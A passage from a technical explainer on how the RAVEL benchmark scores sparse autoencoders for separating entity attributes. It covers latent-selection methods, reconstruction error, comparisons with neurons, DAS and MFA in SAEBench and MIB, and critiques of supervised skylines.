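The interchange intervention copies the latents that stand for an attribute, but an SAE's latents don't come labeled with attributes. An SAE with 16,384 latents has 2^16,384 possible sets of latents, far too many to try. Every evaluation therefore adds a supervised step that uses known attribute values to pick a set. The resulting score depends on both the SAE and the selection method.

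### Picking latents with a probe

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's internal activity. Huang and colleagues used one to choose latents for each attribute:

1. Run the language model on prompts that mention the training entities, and encode the activation at the last token of each name with the SAE.
2. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute's value, such as a city's country, from the latents.
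3. Keep the latents whose weight in the classifier exceeds a threshold ε.

The classifier's loss is

L = prediction error + λ‖w‖₁

where w is the list of weights. The second term, an L1 penalty, sets most of the weights to zero, and a larger λ leaves fewer latents.

This takes little compute because it doesn't require running the language model with changed activations. But the probe therefore selects latents without any data on what changing them would do. Suppose three latents are active on every French city. The classifier needs only one of them to identify France, and the penalty discourages using the others. Copying that one latent's value from Tokyo to Paris leaves the other two at their Paris values, so the model may well still answer "France".

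### Learning a mask

A differentiable binary mask (DBM) chooses latents by trying them out in interventions. It gives each latent i a trainable number mᵢ, which determines a gate between 0 and 1:

gᵢ = σ(mᵢ / T)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and T is called the temperature. The intervention then mixes the latent's two values:

fᵢ = (1 − gᵢ) · fᵢ(base) + gᵢ · fᵢ(source)

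A closed gate keeps the base city's value, and an open one copies the source city's. The SAE decodes the mixture, the rest of the language model runs, and the loss is

L_cause = −log P(source's value of the target attribute) + λ‖m‖₁

Training uses soft gates because a yes-or-no choice has no usable gradient. Gradually lowering the temperature T then pushes each gate toward 0 or 1. With mᵢ = 0.5, the gate is 0.62 at T = 1, 0.99 at T = 0.1 and practically 1 at T = 0.0001. With mᵢ = −0.5, it falls from 0.38 to practically 0 over the same range.

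The cause loss has an obvious weakness, which is that copying every latent satisfies it. Only the penalty keeps the set small. The multi-task version (MDBM) adds a loss for each other attribute B:

L_iso(B) = −log P(base's value of B)

L = L_cause + the mean of L_iso(B) over the other attributes

Opening the gate of a latent that encodes language now raises the loss whenever the prompt is about language. When Huang and colleagues trained masks on the activation's own coordinates, a penalty of about 0.001 worked best for the cause-only mask. The multi-task mask generally did better with no penalty, because the isolation loss already discouraged unnecessary copying.

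SAEBench uses the multi-task mask. Karvonen and colleagues adopted it from Chaudhary and Geiger in place of RAVEL's probe. For each SAE and attribute, the protocol is:

1. Draw 7,000 training examples, half of which test cause and half isolation.
2. Train the mask on them for two epochs (two passes through the data) with a learning rate of 0.001, while the temperature falls from 1 to 0.0001.
3. Apply the mask to 3,000 separate test examples and compute the cause, isolation and disentangle scores.

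The SAE and the language model stay fixed throughout, so the mask is the only thing that learns about countries or languages.

SAEBench's procedure can select very large sets of latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used it to find latents for a city's country in three SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, each with about 65,000 latents. It selected 12,900 latents in the standard ReLU SAE, 2,828 in the TopK SAE and 3,654 in the Matryoshka SAE. Between 40 and 59 per cent of the selected latents had a measurable effect in fewer than eight of the sampled contexts.

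Such rarely active latents probably get in because SAEBench's published settings list no size penalty, and at the final temperature even a slightly positive mᵢ opens the gate. A latent that helped a little on one or two training cities can therefore stay in the set. A mask could also end up consisting of latents for individual cities, and it would then fail on new ones.

### DAS and MDAS

An SAE mask has to choose among directions that the SAE has already fixed. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns its own. Let x be the base activation, x′ the source activation, and W a matrix whose k rows are perpendicular directions of length 1. The intervention replaces x with

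x + WᵀW(x′ − x)

This copies the source's position along the k directions and leaves everything perpendicular to them unchanged. For example, in two dimensions with the single direction (0.6, 0.8), x = (5, 0) has position 3 along that direction and x′ = (0, 10) has position 8. DAS moves x by 5 units along the direction, to (8, 4). Its position along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6) stays at −4.

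Training adjusts W to minimise the same cause loss used for the mask, but omits the penalty because k already limits how much the intervention can copy. MDAS adds the isolation losses as MDBM does.

DAS learns far more parameters than a mask does. With k = 128 on Llama2-7B, W has 524,288 entries, while a mask over 16,384 latents has one parameter per latent, or 16,384 in total. Both methods require running the language model and computing gradients through it for every training example. Huang and colleagues measured about 35 seconds per thousand examples for a mask and about 50 for DAS with 128 dimensions.

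Karvonen and colleagues' combination of MDAS and a mask scored 0.87. They use the combination as a skyline, a reference for what supervision can achieve on the same task. It needed ten epochs of training because of its extra parameters.

### The 2024 results on Llama2-7B

RAVEL's first comparison included an SAE trained on little data by later standards. Huang and colleagues used 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for each entity type and took one activation from each sentence. This is about six activations for each of the SAE's 16,384 latents, although training could reuse them. One pass took about 100 seconds. Karvonen and colleagues later trained each of their SAEs for SAEBench on 500 million tokens.

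The table gives the disentangle scores in per cent, averaged over the five entity types. PCA, or principal component analysis, finds the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. An L1 probe then selected which of these directions to copy, as with the SAE.

| Method | What the supervision consists of | Held-out entities | Held-out templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full swap | None | 40.5 | 39.5 |
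| PCA | Attribute labels, for selection only | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE | Attribute labels, for selection only | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial probe | Attribute labels | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| DBM on coordinates | Answers after interventions | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| MDBM on coordinates | The same, with isolation | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | Answers after interventions | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| MDAS | The same, with isolation | 60.1 | 65.6 |

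The SAE scored 8 to 9 points higher than PCA and 11 to 19 points lower than MDAS. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because they come from one SAE design with little training data. Its latents were also selected with a probe, while most of the methods it was compared with were trained on the interventions themselves.

### Why several scores are below one half

An intervention that changes nothing should score about 50, but the full swap, PCA and the SAE all scored lower. This is partly because the language model makes mistakes, which lower the score for changing nothing to about 47.7 on average. Of the SAE's two scores, 48.6 is above that average and 46.8 is below it.

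The appendix of the RAVEL paper, which lists cause and isolation for every attribute, shows where the rest went. The SAE's feature scored below 50 on 14 of the 23 attributes for held-out entities, and on eight of them it scored below the estimate for doing nothing. Some examples, in per cent:

| Target | Cause | Isolation | Disentangle | Estimate for doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City's language | 5.0 | 91.8 | 48.4 | 48.6 |
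| Laureate's award year | 0.7 | 79.8 | 40.3 | 47.2 |
| Occupation's duty | 4.0 | 68.9 | 36.5 | 48.2 |
| Occupation's industry | 10.5 | 61.7 | 36.1 | 48.2 |

The duty feature almost never produced the source's duty, but it disrupted nearly a third of the answers about other attributes. By RAVEL's measure, this is worse than an empty feature, which changes nothing, so tuning should have rejected the duty feature in favour of an empty one. However, none of the feature sizes and penalty strengths that Huang and colleagues tried was meant to leave the activation unchanged, and their results table doesn't include an empty intervention. Chaudhary and Geiger later plotted the score of an empty intervention beside each method's.

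PCA has a different problem because the probe mostly picked the leading components at every target size. For most attributes, the largest feature also scored best. PCA therefore ended up close to a full swap, which explains why the two have such similar scores.

That near-swap also shows why replacing a whole activation can score well below one half. For cities, at layer 16, replacing PCA's features produced the source's value for the target attribute in 42.2 per cent of cases and preserved the base's other attributes in 35.2 per cent. Some information about the base city may already have passed to later tokens by that layer, leaving the model with information about both cities. For verbs, at layer 7, the cause score was 78.6 per cent and the isolation score only 4.0 per cent, much closer to a complete swap.

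The form of the answers probably affects the scores too. Every method, including MDAS, scored below 50 on the duties of held-out occupations. The recorded duties are phrases such as "treat patients", so an intervention that produced the right duty in different words could fail an exact match.

### Latents that predict and latents that act

A probe finds latents that correlate with an attribute, while a mask finds latents that change the model's answer when copied. The two methods can select different latents. Suppose two latents always have the same activation, but only the second affects later layers. A probe on the first would predict the model's answer perfectly, yet changing that latent would not change the answer.

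This example is adapted from *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* by Guo, Li and Chen (2026). They proved that activations and outputs on ordinary prompts generally don't determine the effect of an intervention. If the intervention moves the activation in a direction in which the prompts never varied, two models could agree on every prompt and still respond to the intervention in opposite ways. The proof allows for a broad class of possible models, but if a particular model's weights are available, a researcher can determine the effect by computing gradients.

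Their alternative, intervention attribution, multiplies the planned change in the activation by the gradient of the model's output and averages the result over prompts. It requires one backward pass per prompt. They compared it with linear probes on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, in tasks that included naming a country's capital or language.

The probe coefficients of latents chosen for having large ones were typically 130 to 400 times as large as the measured effect of a small change to the latent. When Guo and colleagues set single latents to zero, the gradient predicted the direction of the effect in 91 to 97 per cent of cases and the probe in 17 to 35 per cent. In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the latent that an activation-based method ranked first barely changed this probability,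 while removing the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

The comparison of directions is somewhat unfair to probes. The probes in that comparison read only the last token of the prompt, so they predicted zero effect for latents active only on earlier tokens, and a prediction of zero counted as wrong. RAVEL's probe avoids this problem because it reads the same token that the intervention changes.

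Choosing latents by attribution also produced larger effects on new prompts than choosing them by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients, in every combination of model and task. But a latent with a high attribution for country could change the language just as strongly, so a selection rule for RAVEL would have to use attributions for the other attributes too.

RAVEL's 2024 table includes a similar comparison. The adversarial probe and DAS both choose a linear subspace of the same activation, with the same candidate sizes, but the probe learns from attribute labels and DAS learns from the model's answers after interventions. DAS scored 7.7 points higher on held-out entities and 6.4 points higher on held-out templates. But for Nobel laureates, the probe matched DAS on held-out entities and beat it by 60.1 to 46.5 on held-out templates, perhaps because plain DAS isn't trained to preserve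 other attributes.

A direct test of SAEs would require running both a probe and a mask on the same SAE, and none of this evidence comes from such a test. Without one, we can't tell how much of the difference between the SAE scores in RAVEL and SAEBench comes from better SAEs and how much from a better way of choosing latents.

The choice of selector also affects what a score shows. If a probe's latents score poorly, the SAE may still contain a good set that the probe missed. A poor score with a mask is stronger evidence against the SAE, because the mask is trained to select latents that produce the desired answers. For the same reason, a good score with a mask is weaker evidence for the SAE. With thousands of latents to choose from, a mask can score fairly well even on a poor SAE. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an SAE whose encoder stayed at its random starting values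 scored 0.63, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for fully trained ones.

A successful mask also does not show that each of its latents stands for the attribute. Hoang and colleagues removed the selected country latents one at a time and recorded how the model's logits changed in different contexts. Of the 10,632 latents with enough data, only 25 consistently pushed the logits in a single direction. Between 14 and 36 per cent, depending on the SAE, had effects with some simpler structure, usually spread over several directions. Removing one latent differs from copying thousands together, so the set may still change the country reliably, but few of its latents would be useful on their own for controlling "country".

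### Facts lost in reconstruction

Even the right set of latents can fail, because reconstruction error may change the model's answers before any swap takes place. Chaudhary and Geiger checked this by passing GPT-2 small's city activations through four SAEs without editing any latents, and counted how many correct answers survived on the prompts from their two tests. At layer 1, the results were:

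| SAE | Mean squared error | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (TopK) | 152–158 | 95% |
| Bloom (standard) | 516–551 | 47–56% |
| Apollo, trained to preserve the model's output | 2,245–2,576 | 35–67% |
| Apollo, trained to preserve later activations as well | 2,130–2,318 | 0–1% |

The two Apollo SAEs had similar errors but very different results, so the size of the error is a poor guide to what information is lost. A small error along a direction that encodes the country can do more harm than a large one along directions that later layers don't use. At layer 5, all four SAEs preserved between 61 and 90 per cent of the answers.

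However, the last row is hard to reconcile with another result, in which copying country latents with the same SAE led GPT-2 to give the source's country 86 per cent of the time. Both tests decode the SAE's latents, so the near-total loss without a swap may partly reflect how it was measured.

Reconstruction error may also explain some of the low scores on Llama2-7B. The SAE's language feature for cities preserved 91.8 per cent of the other answers, so decoding and swapping together could have caused a loss of only about 5 points. The duty feature lost about 27 points while hardly ever changing the duty. That loss could come from decoding or from information about the source occupation in the copied latents. Encoding and decoding without a swap would distinguish these two causes, but the RAVEL paper reports no such run.

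### Keeping or dropping the error term

A researcher can prevent this damage by adding the error back. Write the base activation as x = x̂ + e, where x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction and e is the error. If the swap changes the decoded output by d, the two options are:

With the error term: x̂ + d + e = x + d

Without it: x̂ + d = x + d − e

If the researcher leaves out the error term, the intervention also removes everything about the base city that the SAE failed to capture.

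Suppose the activation for Paris represents "France" with strength 10, with 7 in the latents and 3 in the error. Copying the country latents from Tokyo replaces the 7 with "Japan" at strength 7. Keeping the error leaves "France" at strength 3, which competes with "Japan". Dropping the error removes "France" and makes the cause test easier, but if "French" is divided in the same way, it also weakens "French" from 10 to 7 and makes the isolation test harder.

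Karvonen and colleagues drop the error term in SAEBench's RAVEL test because keeping it lowered the cause score and often lowered the overall score by about 0.02. The overall score is the average of cause and isolation, so in those cases the loss in cause must have exceeded any gain in isolation by about 0.04. They usually keep the error term in the benchmark's other interventions because they argue that dropping a potentially large error could have unintended effects.

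A higher score is a weak reason to choose an option, since it need not mean a more accurate account of the model. Huang and colleagues warn that the larger the reconstruction error, the less faithful the SAE is to the model under study. A more principled reason to drop the error is that doing so tests the SAE as a complete description of the activation. If an SAE captured nothing about language, dropping the error would remove the language information, and the SAE would fail the isolation test. Keeping the error would leave that information intact, so the SAE would be credited with isolating an attribute it doesn't represent.

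But dropping the error also rewards an SAE for what it misses about the target. In the example, it removes the part of "France" that the latents failed to capture, even though no one had to find it. A high cause score obtained this way doesn't show that the selected latents contain everything the model uses to represent the country. Keeping the error tests this better, because any part of "France" outside the selected latents remains and can still affect the answer.

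Hoang and colleagues compare the model's logits under the unedited SAE reconstruction with its logits after one latent is removed from that reconstruction, so the difference comes only from that latent. The same approach would work for RAVEL. A researcher could measure how many answers stay the same after reconstruction alone and then how many change after the swap, which would separate facts lost in reconstruction from entangled ones.

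The effect of 0.02 is small, but it can matter when SAEs have similar scores. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), five SAEs for Gemma-2-2B that differ only in their training seed have a mean disentangle score of 0.717 and a standard deviation of 0.009. Dropping the error term can therefore move a score by about twice the standard deviation between training runs. Dropping it also complicates comparisons with MIB, where Mueller and colleagues keep the error, and with DAS, which has no reconstruction error.

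## Comparing SAEs with neurons and with supervised subspaces

A disentangle score is hard to interpret without the scores of other methods on the same test. The usual baseline is simpler than an SAE and applies a binary mask to the activation's own coordinates, the "neurons". These coordinates need no additional training, whereas training an SAE can take hundreds of millions of tokens. If the mask does just as well on the neurons, the SAE hasn't made the attributes any easier to separate.

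A skyline is the score of a method that learns its features from the desired answers, such as DAS. If an SAE scores 0.72 on a model where DAS scores 0.75, the SAE is close to the best result so far for that model. If DAS scores 0.95 instead, the model probably separates the attributes better than the SAE's latents do.

With a baseline B, a skyline S and an SAE score X, the share of the gap that the SAE closes is

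(X − B) / (S − B)

For example, with a baseline of 0.60 and a skyline of 0.90, an SAE that scores 0.75 closes half the gap. But the baseline can be no better than a trivial intervention, as seems to have happened in the first study to compare SAEs with neurons in this way.

### Forty cities in GPT-2 small

Chaudhary and Geiger tested whether four public SAEs for GPT-2 small separate a city's country from its continent. GPT-2 small is a weak model, so they put five worked examples (Toronto, Beijing, Miami, Santiago and London) before each question. The 40 cities left after filtering gave 1,600 base-source pairs for each target, including each city paired with itself. Chaudhary and Geiger used 70 per cent of the pairs for training, 10 for validation and 20 for testing.

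For each target they trained a mask over the neurons and over each SAE's latents, using questions about both attributes. For DAS they learned a rotation of the activation together with the mask. The results at layer 1, in per cent, were:

| Features | Country: cause | Country: isolation | Country: score | Continent: cause | Continent: isolation | Continent: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 96 | 46 | 71 | 48 | 97 | 72 |
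| OpenAI SAE | 95 | 51 | 73 | 49 | 97 | 73 |
| Bloom SAE | 49 | 36 | 43 | 37 | 52 | 45 |
| Apollo SAE (output only) | 84 | 24 | 54 | 24 | 81 | 52 |
| Apollo SAE (later activations too) | 86 | 33 | 59 | 32 | 82 | 57 |
| DAS | 94 | 93 | 94 | 94 | 99 | 96 |

Chaudhary and Geiger conclude that SAEs struggle to reach the neuron baseline and that none comes close to DAS. Only the OpenAI SAE, which uses a TopK design, performed about as well as the neurons across the layers. DAS stayed at about 95 per cent for the first seven layers.

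The neuron scores are almost exactly what two trivial interventions would produce, even though they look like partial separation. Suppose two randomly drawn cities share a continent 47 per cent of the time. When country is the target, a complete swap then has a cause score of 100 and an isolation score of 47. When continent is the target, doing nothing has a cause score of 47 and an isolation score of 100. Both average 73.5. The neuron mask's cause and isolation scores were 96 and 46 for country, and 48 and 97 for continent.

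The masks fit this reading. The neuron mask copied 89 per cent of the coordinates when the target was country and 12 per cent when it was continent. This would be expected of a mask that cannot separate the attributes, because cities share a continent more often than a country. Copying every coordinate is therefore the better trivial choice for country, and copying none is better for continent. Layer 5 shows the same pattern, with 97 and 49 for country and 46 and 98 for continent.

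This is an inference from the published accuracies, and Chaudhary and Geiger don't draw it. Their chart of scores by layer includes dotted lines for an empty intervention, but their tables give no values for it. If the inference is right, the continent line should be at about 73 or 74, and the country line should be lower.

The share of coordinates copied would not be enough evidence without the accuracies, because DAS also copied far more coordinates for country (76 per cent) than for continent (21 per cent) and clearly separated the two.

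If 47 per cent of pairs are on the same continent, we can estimate how each method did on the rest. With country as the target, DAS kept the continent right in 93 per cent of all pairs. Assuming it passed all the same-continent pairs, it succeeded on (93 − 47)/53, or about 87 per cent, of the pairs on different continents. The same calculation gives about 8 per cent for the OpenAI SAE, which may be only sampling error in a test of a few hundred pairs. So the SAE and the neurons, which tied at layer 1, probably both failed to separate the attributes.

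The other three SAEs scored well below the trivial level, partly because decoding alone destroyed many of the facts. Bloom's SAE reconstructed the activations more usefully at layer 5 and scored better there, with 64 and 62 per cent. The Apollo SAEs fell to between 39 and 44 per cent at that layer, although their reconstructions preserved most of the model's answers, so decoding and swapping together must have done damage that decoding alone did not.

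At later layers, the model can answer correctly even when the SAE reconstructs activations poorly. At layer 11, the last in GPT-2 small, the Bloom SAE's squared error was over 800,000, compared with about 500 at layer 1, yet the model kept every correct answer. No later layer uses the city token's activation, so replacing it with anything would leave the answer unchanged.

### SAEBench's comparison of designs

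Different people trained these four SAEs in different ways, so we can't tell from the GPT-2 study which design choices matter. Karvonen and colleagues removed most of those differences in SAEBench. They trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs on middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. They varied the number of latents (about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000) and the L0, which is the average number of latents active on a token (from about 20 to 1,000).

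The standard ReLU design did worse on RAVEL than all the others. Matryoshka SAEs did best where L0 is between about 40 and 200, but they reconstruct activations less accurately than TopK and Batch TopK SAEs at the same sparsity. A researcher who chose an SAE by its reconstruction error at a given sparsity would therefore have passed over the design that best separates attributes.

Surprisingly, RAVEL scores were highest when L0 was above 400. Researchers usually keep L0 between 20 and 200, because earlier work found the most interpretable latents in that range. Karvonen and colleagues' explanation is that strong sparsity forces concepts to share latents. If only 20 latents were active on "Paris", they would have to carry everything the SAE records about the city, and a mask can't separate the city's country from its language if one latent carries both.

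SAEs with a higher L0 also reconstruct activations more accurately, so they should lose fewer facts when SAEBench drops the error term. Some of their advantage may therefore come from preserving "French" at all rather than from separating it from "France". Running the test across the same range of L0 with the error term included would distinguish the two explanations.

SAEBench's supervised skyline scored 0.87, but a higher score may be possible, since Karvonen and colleagues judged by inspection when the skyline's training had converged.

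The five Gemma-2-2B SAEs that differ only in their random seed average 0.717. That is about 59 per cent of the way from the floor to the skyline if the floor is one half, and less if SAEBench's test includes matching pairs.

The scores of the same five SAEs have a standard deviation of 0.009, so the difference between two single training runs has a standard deviation of about 0.013. If a new design and an old one are each trained once, the new design needs a lead of about 0.025 for the difference to be distinguishable from chance.

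Karvonen and colleagues also advise comparing designs across a range of sparsities, since a new SAE can score higher on RAVEL just by having more active latents. Few newer designs have shown a clear gain. C²R left the RAVEL score about the same, and AdaptiveK's average of about 0.63 is below that of the five ordinary SAEs.

### MIB's comparison by attribute and model

SAEBench was built to compare SAEs with one another. MIB puts them beside neurons, principal components and DAS, with the same training examples for each. Mueller and colleagues used two public collections of SAEs, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, and trained every mask and every subspace on one pass through about 30,000 examples. They gave DAS an eighth of the residual stream's dimensions. The table shows each method's accuracy at its best layer, in per cent, below the scores of Muratore and Mathis's random subspaces:

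| Features | Gemma: continent | Gemma: country | Gemma: language | Llama: continent | Llama: country | Llama: language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random subspace | 62 | 51 | 55 | 62 | 51 | 57 |
| Whole activation | 62 | 57 | 56 | 62 | 53 | 57 |
| PCA with mask | 70 | 53 | 56 | 74 | 54 | 57 |
| SAE with mask | 72 | 56 | 59 | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| Neurons with mask | 71 | 65 | 58 | 80 | 59 | 64 |
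| DAS | 85 | 67 | 70 | 83 | 64 | 70 |

The SAEs scored one point higher than the neurons in two columns and two to nine points lower in the other four. Averaged over the six columns, DAS scored about 17 points above the random subspaces, the neurons about 10 and the SAEs about 6. So the SAEs achieved roughly a third of DAS's gain, and the neurons more than half.

Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features are no better than neurons for finding known variables, and the RAVEL results support this. On RAVEL, the SAEs' average over layers was higher than that of PCA for every attribute in both models, so their claim that SAE features did worst of all the methods except swapping the whole activation isn't true of that dataset.

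Some of the neurons' advantage is confined to a few layers. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) reprints MIB's scores layer by layer. For country in Gemma-2-2B, the neuron mask scored between 63 and 65 per cent at layers 15 to 17, and at most 57 per cent at any other layer. The SAE mask's highest score was 56 per cent.

Neither mask isolated the attribute in the last layers. On language in Gemma-2-2B, the SAE scored 54.6 per cent in the final three layers and the neurons scored 54.6 or 54.7. On country in Llama-3.1-8B, both scored about 50.5 in the last six layers. Two methods with such different features would be unlikely to score so similarly unless both were changing almost nothing. The scores also match those of the random subspaces, so they provide an independent estimate of the floor.

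Scores in the early layers show that some of the SAE masks were badly trained. An SAE mask that copies no latents would score about 50 per cent on country, because MIB adds the reconstruction error back and tests only prompts that the model answers correctly. The SAE mask scored below 50 per cent in 13 of Gemma's 26 layers, compared with six for the neuron mask, and scored 34 per cent at the first layer. Since the SAE mask could have reached about 50 per cent by copying no latents, these low scores can't show that the SAE lacks the right ones.

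One likely cause is that MIB uses the same settings for a few thousand coordinates as for many thousands of latents, most of which are rarely active. One pass through the data gives few chances to adjust a rare latent's gate. MIB also has no penalty on the mask's size to keep out latents that helped by chance. Mueller and colleagues say they didn't search exhaustively for good settings for any method. Their result therefore applies to these SAEs with this way of selecting latents, and a better-trained mask might narrow the gap with the neurons.

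SAEBench gives some reason to expect that. By the same measure and on the same language model, the SAEs closed about a third of the gap between the floor and the skyline in MIB, and perhaps half or more in SAEBench. But the two benchmarks also differ in their SAEs, source prompts, attributes and treatment of the error term, and no published test varies these one at a time.

### Methods that match or pass DAS

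If DAS marked the limit of what is attainable, no method should score much higher. The organisers of BlackboxNLP 2025, an interpretability workshop, invited researchers to submit new methods to MIB, and one team entered two extensions of DAS. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one extension passes the features through a tanh function, which maps every number into the range from −1 to 1. The other adds a small neural network to the featurizer during training.

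The table compares them on Llama-3.1-8B with the SAEs, DAS and a method called MFA, again at the best layer and in per cent:

| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE with mask | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| MFA with mask | 82 | 63 | 67 |
| DAS | 83 | 64 | 70 |
| DAS with tanh | 89 | 79 | 79 |
| DAS with a small network | 89 | 78 | 79 |

On country, the random subspace scored 51 per cent. The SAE scored 6 points higher, DAS 13 points higher, and DAS with tanh 28 points higher. The SAE therefore achieved 46 per cent of the gain from DAS, but 21 per cent of the gain from DAS with tanh. The SAE's latents are the same in both comparisons, so a claim that an SAE closes half the gap depends heavily on which supervised method is used as the skyline.

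MFA, or mixture of factor analyzers, is the method that Shafran and colleagues propose. It needs no labels to learn its features, so it is a more natural rival to SAEs than DAS is. An SAE describes every activation as a sum of directions from a single list. MFA instead divides the activation space into regions. Each region k has a centre μₖ and a small set of directions Wₖ that describe how activations vary around the centre:

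x ≈ μₖ + Wₖz

Here z gives the activation's position within the region. For Paris, the centre might be a point typical of European capitals, and z would give how Paris differs from it. Training fits the centres and directions to maximize the probability of the real activations under the mixture. A mask then selects which parts to copy, as with an SAE.

MFA beat the SAEs on every attribute in both models, by 4 to 14 points. Shafran and colleagues also report that it beat DAS on continent, by 85.7 to 84.2 per cent on Gemma-2-2B and by 81.6 to 81.1 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B. However, the MIB paper gives DAS scores of 85 and 83 per cent, which would put MFA less than one point ahead on Gemma and behind on Llama. The safer conclusion is that MFA matched DAS on continent. MFA scored lower than DAS on country and language.

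The comparison with SAEs is also uneven. Shafran and colleagues fitted these MFAs to activations from MIB's own RAVEL training prompts, with 25 or 50 regions and 400 passes through the data. They also trained much larger MFAs on 100 million activations from general text, but did not use them for RAVEL. The Gemma Scope and Llama Scope SAEs had to cover all kinds of text. An SAE trained only on prompts about cities might do better too.

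The control experiments suggest that the regions don't explain the method's advantage on RAVEL. A single factor analysis, which has one centre and one set of directions for all activations, matched the full mixture. Using only the centres worked about as well, scoring 86 per cent on continent, 64 on language and 59 on country in Gemma-2-2B. Since either half of the method is enough by itself, the advantage may come mainly from fitting a small model to the right prompts. The regions mattered much more on MIB's multiple-choice task, where the single factor analysis scored 35 per cent on Gemma and the mixture scored 80.

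The scores by layer also raise doubt about whether MFA finds where the model represents a city's continent. On Llama-3.1-8B, MFA scored about 82 per cent on continent at almost every layer from 14 to the last, while the SAE and neuron masks declined towards the end. In these later layers, the intervention is probably acting on the last token of the prompt, which MIB also allows. Changing the upcoming answer selectively is a real achievement, but it can be done without finding that representation.

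### Whether a supervised subspace is a fair standard

Chaudhary and Geiger infer from the high DAS scores that GPT-2 small has separate linear subspaces for country and continent. They argue that an SAE whose latents spanned those subspaces could do as well as DAS. This assumes that DAS finds something the model normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) challenged that assumption in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* They argue that a subspace can control a model's answer without taking part in how the model ordinarily produces it.

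A network with three hidden units shows how this can happen. On input x, the units take the values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The network therefore returns x, which comes entirely from the third unit. The first unit tracks the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

Now take an input of 1 as the base and 5 as the source, and copy the position along a direction that mixes the first two units equally:

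1. The base gives (1, 0, 1) and the source gives (5, 0, 5).
2. Copying the source's position along the direction (1, 1, 0) adds (2, 2, 0) to the base, which gives (3, 2, 1).
3. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the source's answer.

The intervention works perfectly, although the third unit still has its base value. The first unit supplies the information about the source, and the second unit passes it to the output, which the second unit never does on a real input. Makelov and colleagues call such a result an interpretability illusion. They reported cases in real language models, including in factual recall, which RAVEL tests.

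Two natural checks fail to detect the problem. The first is to test the intervention on new inputs, but it gives the right answer for every pair. The second is to copy everything except the chosen direction, to see whether the information lies elsewhere. This gives (3, −2, 5), and the output is 2 × (−2) + 5 = 1, the base's answer, so the direction appears to carry all the information. The second unit does reveal the illusion, because it takes values of 2 and −2 when its natural value is always 0.

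*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) disputes the argument. Several of its authors had helped develop DAS and RAVEL. They object that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it includes explanations that most people would find intuitive and desirable. They also argue that the illusions found in real models result from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the subspaces.

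A subspace that is partly inactive on ordinary inputs can still be used to control the model, since the answer changes as intended. The inactive part matters a great deal, though, if the aim is to learn how the model represents a country. Skylines serve this second aim, because they are supposed to show how much separation the model contains for an SAE to find.

Liu and Chen's later experiments give each side some support. DAS readily used the pathways they planted, but it almost never relied on abnormal units in unaltered GPT-2 and Pythia. Nobody has published the same check for DAS on RAVEL's cities, so we don't know how much of the skyline comes from unnatural pathways.

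Arad and colleagues warn that non-linear featurizers are expressive enough to locate almost any feature, including features that aren't in the model. They cite *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, in which Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, any neural network can be aligned with any algorithm if the map between them may be arbitrarily complex.

In the extreme case, a featurizer that had memorised the activation of every city could separate the cities' attributes perfectly, even if the model itself did not. It could map the activation for Paris to three coordinates, "France", "Europe" and "French". If a researcher then changed the first to "Japan", the featurizer could return whatever activation makes the model answer as expected.

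DAS has much less room for this, because it can only choose directions and copy positions along them. The two methods from the shared task lie between DAS and the extreme case. The small network adds a lot of flexibility but scored no higher on RAVEL than the tanh function alone. This suggests that memorising isn't the main source of the two methods' gain, but doesn't rule it out. Arad and colleagues call for further checks that the features correspond to variables the model uses.

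A supervised skyline can therefore be too low, if better methods can still find more separation (as happened with country on Llama-3.1-8B), or too high, if some of its successes depend on routes that the model never uses. It isn't fair to count those successes against an SAE that misses them, because SAEs are trained only on ordinary activations, and nothing in that training encourages them to represent a route that is always inactive.

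The comparison with neurons doesn't depend on settling this dispute. The masks for neurons and SAE latents are trained on the same answers, and both only select or reject existing units, so neither can create new directions. Even without the DAS comparison, MIB's SAEs failed to beat the neurons they were meant to improve on.

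## Whether a high score shows that an SAE has learned the attributes

Neurons and supervised subspaces put an SAE's score on a scale, but a good position on that scale doesn't settle what the SAE has learned. Suppose an SAE scores 0.74 and a researcher concludes that its latents represent country, continent and language. The inference needs four premises:

1. An SAE that had not learned the attributes would score clearly lower.
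2. The score would come out about the same if the researcher repeated the test or retrained the SAE.
3. SAEs that represent the attributes better get higher scores.
4. If a group of latents can change one attribute selectively, each latent in the group represents that attribute.

The fourth premise is necessary for a claim about what a particular latent means, but not for a claim about the SAE as a whole. Most people who use SAEs want to make the first kind of claim.

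### SAEs with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested how well an SAE scores when training can't freely change all of it. They used three designs:

- **Frozen decoder.** Each latent has a random direction that never changes. Training can still adjust which inputs activate the latent.
- **Frozen encoder.** The weights that determine which inputs activate each latent keep their random starting values. Training can adjust the activation thresholds and the latents' directions.
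- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each direction starts at random and can move, but its cosine similarity with its starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.

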